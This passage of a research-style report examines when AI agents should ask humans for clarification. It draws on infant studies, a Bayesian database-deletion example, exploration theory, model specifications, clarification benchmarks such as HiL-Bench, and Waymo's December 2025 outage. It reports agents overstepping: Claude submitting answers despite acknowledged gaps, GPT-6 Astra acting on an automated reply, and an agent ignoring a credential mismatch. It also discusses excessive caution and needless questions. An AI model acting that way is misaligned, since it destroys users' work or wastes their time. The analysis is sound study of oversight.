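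In the last experiment, another 40 infants saw either the wall event or one in which a toy stayed on a surface or seemed to float beyond its edge. They then had 60 seconds to play with that toy and a new one. After a normal event they explored both about equally, but after an impossible one they preferred the toy that had surprised them. They also tended to bang a toy that had passed through a wall, a sensible test of solidity, and to drop one that had floated, a sensible test of support. This evidence is modest because each group had only ten infants. The difference was statistically significant for banging (p = 0.029), but for dropping it was slightly above the usual cut-off of 0.05 (p = 0.056).

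Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe a similar result from a 2017 study by Sim and Xu. An experimenter drew balls from two boxes that each held many colours, and the sample from one box was improbably all one colour. Afterwards, 13-month-olds spent more time touching and reaching into that box. According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, developmental psychologists disagree about whether distinctive visual features alone might explain why infants look longer at unexpected events. Such features explain less well why infants choose different tests for different surprises.

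Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don’t know*, studied asking. They tested 80 infants aged 20 months. On each trial, an experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes. On some trials a curtain blocked the infant's view, so the infant could only guess where the toy was. After 3 to 12 seconds, the infant pointed to the box they wanted. The experimenters taught half of the infants that they could turn to their caregiver for help instead.

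When infants who could ask for help chose a box, they pointed to the right one 66% of the time, compared with 56% for infants who could not ask. They made about as many correct choices as the other group but fewer wrong ones, because they asked for help on some of the trials they would have got wrong. Infants who asked at least once in each condition asked more often after longer delays and when the curtain had hidden the toy's location.

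However, 14 of the 40 infants who had learned to ask never did, and their accuracy was 56%, the same as in the group without the option. Those who did ask reached 72%. Some infants in the group without the option also turned to their parents, but no more often on hard trials than on easy ones. Goupil and colleagues conclude that infants needed to learn that help was available before they could use it strategically.

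These infants asked because they had forgotten something or never seen it, which is closer to low confidence than to a conflict with their expectations. *Two-year-olds’ visual exploration of response options during memory decisions predicts metamemory monitoring* also cautions that the mental processes behind such requests for help are unclear. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a surprised infant would ask.

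Gweon and Schulz compared asking with investigating in 16-month-olds whose toy failed to work. Either the child was using the toy wrongly or the toy was broken. Asking for help tests the first explanation by letting someone else try the same toy, and picking up another toy tests the second. The infants chose according to which cause was more likely, asking for help more often when they were probably using the toy wrongly. Infants also seem to choose whom to ask. In *I don't know but I know who to ask*, 12-month-olds turned to the better-informed adult, and only when they needed information.

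### Checking the server before asking

The agent that found customer orders in the test database can make a similar choice. It now assigns a probability of 0.447 to being connected to production, the live shop. Under the earlier rule, where a question counts as 10 minutes and a wrong deletion as 600, it should delete the table only if that probability is below about 0.017.

Suppose the agent runs a read-only check that gives the right answer 95% of the time, whichever server it is on, and the result is "test". By Bayes' rule,

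P(production | "test") = (0.447 × 0.05) / (0.447 × 0.05 + 0.553 × 0.95) ≈ 0.041

The belief has fallen by more than 90%, but deleting the table would still lose about 24 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. A second independent check with the same result lowers the belief to about 0.002 and the expected loss to just over a minute, so the agent no longer needs to ask about the choice of server.

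If the agent plans to run only one such check, it might as well skip it, because it would have to ask whatever the result. A single check could replace the question only if it were right about 98% of the time. Two checks can be worthwhile even though neither is good enough alone. Suppose each takes a minute, and the agent asks as soon as either result is "production". About half the time, both results will be "test" and the agent won't ask. Counting the remaining risk of a wrong deletion as lost time, this approach takes about 7 minutes on average, compared with 10 for asking immediately.

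This depends on the checks being independent. If both read the same outdated settings file, the second adds no information and the belief stays at 0.041. If the second check repeats half of the first one's errors, two results of "test" lower the belief only to about 0.021, which is still too high. The agent would do better to use different sources, for example by reading the connection settings and then watching whether new orders arrive.

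### Facts to look up and wishes to ask about

Even perfect checks of the server would not settle whether a colleague still needs the data in the table. In the earlier example with three world models, the agent gave probabilities of 0.11 to dummy rows, 0.44 to orders that a colleague had copied over, and 0.45 to the live shop. If the checks rule out the live shop, the probability of copied orders rises to 80%. Suppose there is an even chance that the colleague still needs them, and that replacing them would take an hour. Deleting the table would then lose 24 minutes on average, so the agent should still ask a question, but now about whether the colleague needs the orders.

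By Anthropic's distinction, the agent can research the server's name, but only a person can tell it whether anyone still wants the orders. Many questions combine a fact with a wish, so it helps to separate the two. Once the agent has identified the server, it can ask "Do you still need these copied orders?", which is easier to answer than "Should I continue?"

People can also write down some of their wishes so that an agent can look them up instead of asking. Anthropic's products let users choose, for each kind of action, whether the agent may always take it, needs approval or may never take it. A user might let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it invites anyone to a meeting. A written preference can become outdated, though, and it may not cover the case at hand. Permission to clear test databases, given when they held only dummy rows, is weak evidence that the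 user wants these orders deleted.

### Why an agent cannot try everything

Read-only checks are a mild form of investigation because they don't change the environment. A curious agent may also learn by changing things. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, proves that an agent that explores enough to guarantee eventual success in every possible environment will also destroy itself, unless its destruction becomes impossible.

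Here, "every possible environment" means every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in each of them, its expected future reward eventually becomes as high as possible given its current situation. This is a modest standard, since an agent stuck in a trap can meet it by doing as well as it can there. The proof also assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", a course of action that leads to nearly maximal reward forever.

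The main step shows that such an agent must try everything:

1. Suppose that in some situation that keeps recurring, the agent tries a certain plan 50 times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves identically up to this point, but in which the 51st attempt brings maximal reward forever.
3. The agent never makes that attempt, so nothing it observes can tell it which environment it is in.
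4. In the second environment it therefore passes up maximal reward forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal there.

The same argument works for any number of attempts and any plan that a program could carry out. The agent must therefore repeat every such plan without end, including plans that could destroy it. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of doing so, the chance of surviving k separate attempts is at most

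(1 − ε)^k

With ε at 0.1%, this is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000. The theorem shows that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or goes out of the agent's reach, meaning that the agent has no more recognisable opportunities to cause it. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the second outcome incapacitation. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but an autopilot that could not crash its aircraft, whatever commands it gave, would have very little control over it.

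As a child, one of the three wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to try the jump even if it also thought flight unlikely.

The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and it covers only agents with this very strong guarantee. The curious agents that play Montezuma's Revenge have no such guarantee, and they explore for a limited time in a game that restarts when they die. In practice, designers cannot promise both that an agent will find the best policy in any world and that it will survive the search.

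Much of learning theory avoids the result by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake, but that is false of a server with no backups. If a heaven did exist and the agent recognised it, the agent could stop exploring, although the three best-known asymptotically optimal designs would keep trying everything. A designer could also require good results in only a limited set of environments that excludes the strange ones the proof relies on.

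Alternatively, the agent can give up the guarantee. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises its expected reward under its current beliefs, may stop exploring when it expects exploring to reduce its reward. In a simplified example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other has a 50% chance of never giving any reward. Otherwise, it gives a reward of 1 from some unknown step onwards, possibly the first. Trying the second action at the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Trying it again would then have an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent chooses the first action instead. It may miss a better reward, but without the guarantee it doesn't have to keep exploring.

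The last option is to let a mentor do the exploring. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does this because its caution discourages it from trying anything new. The 2020 paper on curiosity proposes a similar agent, Mentee, which combines investigating with asking. It estimates how much it would learn from watching the mentor act for a while, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. Mentee thus treats expected information gain as a reason to ask for help, whereas a curious agent usually treats it as a reason to explore. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can only learn a finite amount, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor.

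Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested an approximate version of Mentee on a grid of 100 squares containing walls, reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where every trap was and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Most people know less about a company's servers than this mentor knew about the traps. Mentee could also cause a disaster when acting on its own beliefs, because only its exploration goes through the mentor.

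### Agents that minimise surprise

In *active inference*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, an agent's main purpose is to reduce surprisal. It can revise its beliefs to fit what it observes, or act so that its observations fit what it expects. The database agent could revise its beliefs by concluding that it is connected to the live shop. It could change its observations by connecting to the right server, but also by deleting the orders, since the table would then contain nothing unexpected.

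According to the *dark-room objection*, an agent that only wanted to avoid surprise would find a dark, silent room and stay there, where nothing unpredictable would ever happen. People and animals don't behave like this. The database agent could do the equivalent by closing the table and never opening another, which would make its predictions perfectly accurate.

One reply is that surprise depends on what kind of agent is in the room. An animal whose model of itself includes regular meals would find it surprising to go hungry in the dark. Another is that agents also value information, which a dark room does not provide. Hashash and colleagues, whose June 2026 paper Friston co-wrote, include both ideas in the score they use to compare plans. One way to write it is

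expected free energy = −expected information gain − average of log p(o | C)

Lower scores are better. The preferences C assign a high probability p(o | C) to observations that the agent should seek, such as an undamaged car. Suppose the database agent can look at a blank screen or read the server's name, and prefers none of the three possible results (blank, "test" and "production") over the others. Looking at the blank screen scores log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the name identifies the server with certainty, reading it has an expected information gain of 0.99 bits and scores 0.59, so the agent reads it.

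This answers the objection only for suitable preferences. If C gives the blank screen a probability of 0.8 and each name 0.1, the blank screen scores 0.32 and reading the name scores 2.33, so the agent now stays in the dark. The first reply also changes what "surprise" means. A hungry animal that has been in the dark for a week can predict its hunger perfectly well but lacks something it wants. Once the model's expectations include wishes, high surprise doesn't always mean that an observation conflicts with a prediction. A designer also has to choose those wishes, just as someone has to choose the reward in reinforcement learning.

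Hashash and colleagues use surprise to decide when an agent should think harder. The agent normally follows a policy π that it learned in training. When the surprisal of an observation passes a threshold, the agent simulates several plans in its world model and adjusts the probability of each action a:

new π(a) ∝ old π(a) × e^(−γθQ(a))

Q(a) is the surprise the agent expects to follow from action a, γ is its confidence in its planning, and θ is its current surprise on a scale from 0 to 1. When θ is close to 0, the agent acts out of habit. If γ is 0.5 and Q is 10 lower for braking than for accelerating, the odds of braking over accelerating rise about fourfold when θ is 0.29 and almost 150-fold when θ is 1.

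They tested the idea on a simulated car approaching an intersection. The car could speed up, slow down or keep its speed, and the environment had only 64 states. During training, pedestrians crossed only when the car's light was red, but in the test one crossed when it was green. An ordinary reinforcement learner reached its destination in 3% of runs, and a version that tracked its uncertainty and planned at every step did so in 5%. The surprise-triggered car reached its destination in every run. It stopped, waited about eight steps for the pedestrian to cross, and drove on. It planned on about 63% as many steps as the version that always planned.

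The test was narrow. The car's state description already included pedestrians and traffic lights, so the car only had to recognise an unusual combination of familiar things, whereas the CoinRun agent apparently had no representation of the coin. The car's behaviour was also sensitive to the surprise threshold, which was set at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Surprise rose to 0.29 when the pedestrian appeared and fell to 0.19 once the road was clear, so a slightly lower threshold could have kept the car in its planning mode on an empty road.

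The car also learned from these encounters. Over 50 episodes, the probability it gave to a pedestrian crossing on green rose from 0.25 to 0.9, and the surprisal fell from 1.95 bits to about 0.2. Its habitual probability of slowing down rose from 0.3 to 0.92, so it no longer needed to plan. This works well if the agent handled the first encounters correctly. If a database agent wrongly deleted customer orders 50 times and nobody reported it, learning in the same way would lead it to stop being surprised by the orders and delete them out of habit.

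None of the car's options involves asking a person. Hashash and colleagues mention a robot model, π0.7, that needs people to supply extra reasoning in situations outside its training, and they treat this as a limitation to overcome. But a real failure they cite shows how hard it can be for a machine to find a safe response alone. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, several Waymo robotaxis stopped abruptly in the middle of intersections where the traffic lights had gone out, and the company had to suspend its service. Stopping blocked the road there, although it was the right response to the simulated jaywalker.

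## Training and testing language-model agents to ask

A coding agent can usually ask its user a question and wait, whereas a car in an intersection has seconds to decide what to do. Whether the agent asks depends largely on its training. Developers now write down when they want their models to ask, and researchers have begun to train and test the skill directly.

### What developers want

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, and the company also uses it in training. It explains that Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. Strict rules make the most sense where mistakes are very serious, but they can't anticipate every situation, and training on a narrow rule can change a model's behaviour much more broadly. In the document's example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone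 discusses emotions, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping. A rule to ask before every step might have a similar effect.

Anthropic's constitution favours “raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed” over acting on assumptions. But Askell and Carlsmith warn that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and treat excessive caution as just as real a risk as causing harm.

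Anthropic also builds ambiguous training scenarios and rewards Claude for pausing instead of assuming. As a sign that the training works, it reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt complex tasks only slightly more often. Without figures for a model trained without these scenarios, it is hard to know how much of the difference the training caused. Rewarding pauses in ambiguous scenarios could also teach a model to pause in clear situations too, unless other scenarios reward it for continuing.

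OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a guideline from the February 2025 version: “State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate.” Stating an assumption is faster than asking because the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer, and the user can still correct it. But this works only if the user can undo the result. If the agent told the developer with the test database only after the deletion that it had assumed the orders were fake, that would help little.

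OpenAI (2025) applied the idea to agents in the October 2025 version. In one example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions as appropriate.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people want. Models that infer preferences from earlier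 conversations could ask fewer questions, but they could also guess wrong more often. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the change is probably not dramatic.

### Separating the request from the action

An agent with a single confidence score can't show whether it doubts the request or its own next move. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* proposes two scores, which the agent writes out as ordinary text. The method needs no extra training and works with models that developers can reach only through a paid service. At each step:

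1. The agent reads the goal, the latest observation and the record so far, and reasons about them.
2. It rates how incomplete the request is. A score of 0 means that there is exactly one correct reading, 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they did not state, and 1 means that critical details are missing. It also explains the score.
3. It proposes an action, with a separate confidence score and another explanation.
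4. If the request score is at least 0.5, the agent asks for clarification instead of acting.
5. All of this goes into the record, so the agent can take it into account at the next step.

The agent might give “clear the test database” a request score of 0.5, because the developer could want to delete just the rows or the whole tables. It would then ask which the developer meant, no matter how sure it was of the commands for each.

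The tests used shopping tasks and household chores in simulated environments. In half the tasks, the researcher removed part of the instructions. For example, a shopping request might omit the product's colour and material, and a chore might become “put a mug somewhere”. If the agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the full instructions.

Researchers usually score such decisions with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Precision is the share of the agent's requests for clarification that came on incomplete tasks, and recall is the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked. The table gives averages over five models, and the last row shows what an agent would score by asking every time.

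| Method | Shopping | Household chores |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score, then forgotten | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence score, kept in the record | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate score for the request | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Asking on every task | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The separate score clearly helped, but an agent could have matched its F1 on chores and beaten it on shopping by always asking, because half the tasks were incomplete. Always asking would give the correct decision 50% of the time, while the method averaged 68% on chores and 49% on shopping. Part of the improvement may also come from the method's prompt, which, unlike the others, told the agent to be meticulous and to consider whether a real user would accept any valid option.

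One model, GPT-OSS-120B, asked questions about only a quarter of the incomplete shopping requests but most of the complete ones. Perhaps detailed requests are harder to match with a product, and the model asked when its searches failed. If so, the test counted it as a mistake to ask after an unexpected result.

The extra score also reduced task success. Averaged over all models and five sets of tasks, success fell from 28.6% with one score that the agent did not retain to 27.0% with two that it did. With GPT-5.1 on simulated websites, it fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. In some failed runs, the agent wrote at length about whether the request was complete and then reasoned little about the action.

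### Choosing questions by information gain

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* gives the job of asking to a second, smaller model, the clarifier. Whenever the main agent uses a tool, the clarifier reads the result and either writes a question for the user or stays silent. Its training works as follows:

1. The clarifier reads the record x of a task whose true goal G the researchers know.
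2. It writes several alternative questions.
3. A simulated user answers each one, but reveals something about the task only if the question is specific and relevant. With a more forthcoming user, the clarifier could earn rewards for vague questions.
4. The program measures how much more probable the true goal becomes after each question Q and answer A.
5. Training makes the clarifier more likely to write the questions that scored above the average of their group.

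The reward for a question is

reward = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

where L is the length of the goal in tokens. Suppose the developer wants to delete the rows and keep the tables, and a ten-token description of that goal has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the clarifier asks “Should I keep the empty tables?” and the answer raises the probability to 1 in 100, the reward is 0.46 (using natural logarithms). “Should I continue?” might get a yes that leaves the probability unchanged, for a reward of zero. Staying silent also earns zero, and a question that brings in distracting information can earn less than that, so the clarifier has a reason to keep quiet.

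This reward counts only shifts in the model's beliefs towards the true goal, whereas Bayesian surprise would count any large shift, including one in the wrong direction. That makes the reward a better training signal, but someone has to know the true goal in advance, which limits the method to prepared tasks.

The researchers trained a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on customer service tasks for a simulated shop. They tested it with five different agents on 115 new shop tasks and 50 tasks for an airline, which it had not seen in training. The agents' average success rate rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with it, and the clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times as large asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate slightly, to 23.0%.

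The gains are small. The airline result improved by 5.4 points, which is fewer than three tasks out of 50. Asking for missing information also left little room for improvement. Qwen3-8B, the agent in the most detailed tests, succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions, 17.8% with the trained clarifier and 18.0% with full instructions from the start, so most of its failures were not caused by missing information.

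The choice of reward mattered more. A well-written question may not get the agent any useful information. When the researchers rewarded questions that another language model judged to be good, the agent's success rate on airline tasks fell to 8.0%, compared with 14.3% for the same agent without any clarifier.

### HiL-Bench

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, tests agents on tasks they can't complete without asking questions. The benchmark began as 150 software tasks and 150 database questions that leading models could already handle. Experts then put three to five gaps into each one, for a total of 1,131.

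In 42% of cases, the gap is a missing fact. An agent might have to count "quick" pit stops in motor racing without a definition of quick. Another 36% involve an ambiguous request, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, a region people define differently. The remaining 22% involve a contradiction, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in the south.

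Each gap has a single right answer, which the agent cannot guess or find by searching. Trinh and colleagues discarded tasks that models could solve more than 5% of the time without asking. They also required at least one model to do well when given all the answers, so that the gaps would be the main obstacle.

Agents discover most gaps only while working. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description and the option to ask.

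The agent asks through a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. Behind it, a language model compares each question with the list of gaps. It returns the missing answer if the question targets one of them, and otherwise replies “irrelevant question”. The score, Ask-F1, applies the F1 formula to individual questions:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

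Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

The next table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Databases, all facts given | Databases, agent must ask | Software, all facts given | Software, agent must ask |
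|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe scores falling from up to 89% to as low as 4%, but those two figures come from different models. The lowest-scoring model, GPT-5.3-Codex, fell from about 77% to 4%, averaged over both kinds of task.

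The fall is so steep partly because an agent fails the whole task if it leaves one gap unresolved. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each gap, as Claude did on databases, and each task has four independent gaps. The agent would resolve most gaps overall, but it would resolve all four in only about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would resolve all four at least once on about 36% of tasks, which is close to Claude's 39%.

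Trinh and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly failed to notice the gaps and confidently built on wrong beliefs. Gemini asked more on the database tasks, but its questions were often too broad. Claude sometimes recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. In 45% of the failures that involved departing from the request, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted an answer, so better detection would do little for those cases.

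### Training on HiL-Bench and newer scores

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end it also earned the share of gaps it had found. Leaving out that last part, a question with probability p of being relevant is worth asking when

0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0

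which means when p is above 25%. The final reward lowers the threshold further. This training therefore favours asking even when a question will probably turn out to be irrelevant, which may suit models that ask too little but would annoy a busy developer.

Elfeki and colleagues report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on databases and 17 on software, and that the models also solved more tasks. A model trained only on databases improved on software too, so it had probably learned something more general than a list of typical database questions. But each test set had only 30 tasks.

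Commercial models have improved much more since then. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, as of early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 scores about 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 77% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, scores 32%, and GPT-5.3-Codex still scores 4%. These are probably the percentages of tasks solved within three attempts. The test setup may have changed, since Claude Opus 4.6's score has risen from 24% to 38%, but the top two models still score about twice that.

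The best agents now do about as well when they have to ask for missing facts as early-2026 models did when given every fact. Leading models can now tell when to ask on tasks like these. However, their success rates don't show how many needless questions they asked, because only Ask-F1 penalises those. Two thirds of the tasks are also public, so developers could have trained their models on them or on similar ones.

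### When Claude Code stops

Benchmarks test how agents handle gaps that researchers deliberately leave in tasks. The best evidence from ordinary work is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. In 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and the difference was larger on harder tasks.

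Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude presents a plan for approval before it starts, may also affect the numbers. Complex tasks also contain more decisions, so even an agent with no sense of its own uncertainty might ask more often on them.

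Anthropic also had Claude identify why it had stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The last column below indicates whether each reason could result from a conflict between expectation and observation.

| Reason for stopping | Share | Could a conflict be the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Seldom |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Yes, if something failed unexpectedly |
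| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Seldom, since the gap is in the instructions |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Yes, if the agent expected to have access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Yes, if something looked wrong |

None of the five categories is itself a conflict. If every stop in the three rows marked "yes" had followed a surprise, conflicts would explain 44% of stops, but the real share is probably far smaller. Many requests for test results are routine, and a user may not have supplied a password yet. The categories describe what Claude asked the user for, not what it had just seen, so they can't show how many stops followed a conflict. For example, the agent at PocketOS did not stop at a credential mismatch, but if it had, the stop would probably have been listed under missing access.

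The sample includes only cases where Claude stopped. Judging whether it stops often enough would also require a count of the times it saw something odd and carried on. The sample also dates from late 2025 and early 2026, before the large improvements on HiL-Bench.

### The case against frequent questions

Users have reason to object when an agent stops too often. In the Claude Code study, the second most common reason for interrupting Claude (17%) was that it was slow, hanging or excessive, though presumably only some of those complaints were about questions. The most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and some of those users might have welcomed a question earlier. Trinh and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complaining that agents “don't ask humans, lack the right context, and try to one-shot everything”.

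Asking too many questions can also make an agent's work worse. In the information-gain paper's experiments, average success rose from about 15% when the clarifier could ask no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. The researchers suggest that a long exchange fills the agent's record with material that distracts it from the task.

A third of Claude's stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and these are the obvious ones to cut. By the cost rule, the agent should pick an approach and mention its choice if both would work and switching later is easy, but it should ask if the wrong choice would waste a day of work.

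Anthropic believes that its models can already handle more autonomy than they use. When Anthropic's own staff used Claude, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This shows that results can improve while people step in less, but not that interventions were getting in the way, because better models could explain both changes.

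Plan Mode is one attempt to keep people in control with fewer interruptions. The user reviews the whole plan once, so Claude doesn't have to ask about each action. This suits decisions that are visible at the start. In the database example, though, the developer would have approved a sensible plan to delete dummy rows before the agent opened the table, so the approval wouldn't cover what the agent found there.

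Some agents have instructions to proceed without asking, which makes sense for a job that runs overnight, when nobody would see a question until morning. The prompts in the experiments with planted solutions also included this instruction. OpenAI has found that instructions stressing persistence can make a model more likely to overstep. An agent with such instructions can still skip the doubtful step, finish the rest and report what it found.

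### Missing instructions and real conflicts

Most tests of asking measure how agents respond to incomplete instructions. The shopping and household tasks measure only this, since the researcher created each gap by deleting words from the request. The clarifier comes closer to reacting to an observation because it reads a tool's result before deciding whether to ask, but its reward still depends on recovering a goal that the user left vague.

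HiL-Bench falls in between. Its agents discover most gaps by exploring, and 22% of the gaps are contradictions. But many of these are between two statements in the task description, which is why contradictions were the easiest gaps for Claude to find without exploring. An agent can spot these by reading carefully, without predicting anything.

The tests that most closely resemble a real conflict give the agent a clear task and then show it something that should change its plan. Liu and colleagues did this in some of their paired tasks, and OpenAI did it with access errors and unexpected changes to a user's files. Those tests mainly measure whether the agent holds back or preserves the user's work, and are less informative about whether it asks the right question.

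Training on missing facts may still help agents handle conflicts, as training on databases helped with software. But an agent that has learned to look for gaps in its instructions will find none when the developer has named the server, the table and the command. A direct test would give the agent those complete instructions in every run, but fill the table with dummy rows in half the runs and with customers' orders in the other half. It would penalise the agent for asking about the dummy rows and for failing to ask about the orders.

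## What happens after the agent asks or stops

Suppose the database agent passes that test and asks about the customers' orders. Someone still has to see the question, understand it and answer it correctly, and the agent has to avoid doing harm while it waits. In December 2025, robotaxis in San Francisco blocked streets because too many were waiting for answers at once.

### From the question to the next action

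The agent first has to reach a state in which it can wait safely. The database agent has deleted nothing, but it may have locked the table to prepare for the deletion, which would make every other program that needs the table wait too. It should release the lock before it asks.

The question should include what the agent expected, what it found and what it has done so far. For example, the agent could write, "I expected about 300 dummy rows in the orders table. I found 4,000 orders with delivery addresses and today's date. I haven't deleted anything. Is this the live shop?" If it only asks "Should I continue?", a developer who still thinks the table holds dummy rows will probably say yes, because the question leaves out the conflict.

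The agent may get no answer because the developer is asleep or the message went to a channel nobody reads. It needs rules for how long to wait, whom to try next, and what to do if nobody replies. An automated reply shouldn't count as permission, although GPT-6 Astra sometimes went ahead after receiving only that.

A real answer can also be wrong. If the developer replies that this is the test server, but the server's name includes "production", the agent should point out the contradiction before it deletes anything. Similarly, all seven robotaxi companies in a 2026 Senate inquiry said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. But according to Senator Markey's office, a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* raises the opposite possibility, that a car might reject everything its remote staff suggest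 and stay stuck.

The agent can then learn too much or too little from the answer. Suppose the developer says that a colleague copied the orders and has finished with them. If the agent remembers this as "orders in test databases can be deleted", it may later delete orders that someone needs. If it remembers nothing, it will ask the same question again. It is safer to store the reason along with the answer, so that the agent can check whether the reason still applies.

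Before it resumes, the agent should also check that nothing important has changed. If the developer answers after a two-hour lunch, the colleague may have started using the orders again.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo runs driverless taxis in the city. They treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply. The assistant gives advice but doesn't drive the car.

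Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. The timeline below combines the account Waymo (2026) gave state regulators in January with the city's records from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
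| About 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals, which cause its cars no notable trouble for several hours |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and replies slow down |
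| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, gets stuck behind a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew on its way to a fire |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. One car could stop several times, so the figure of more than 1,500 confused robotaxis in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) is a count of stops rather than cars.

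Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made more than three quarters of the 7,000 crossings without a long stop. The cars handled most dark signals well, but the remaining delays were enough to block streets that were already full.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stuck Waymo car blocked public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The agency acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut in its records, and it believes busy staff left many incidents unreported.

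### Explanations and criticism

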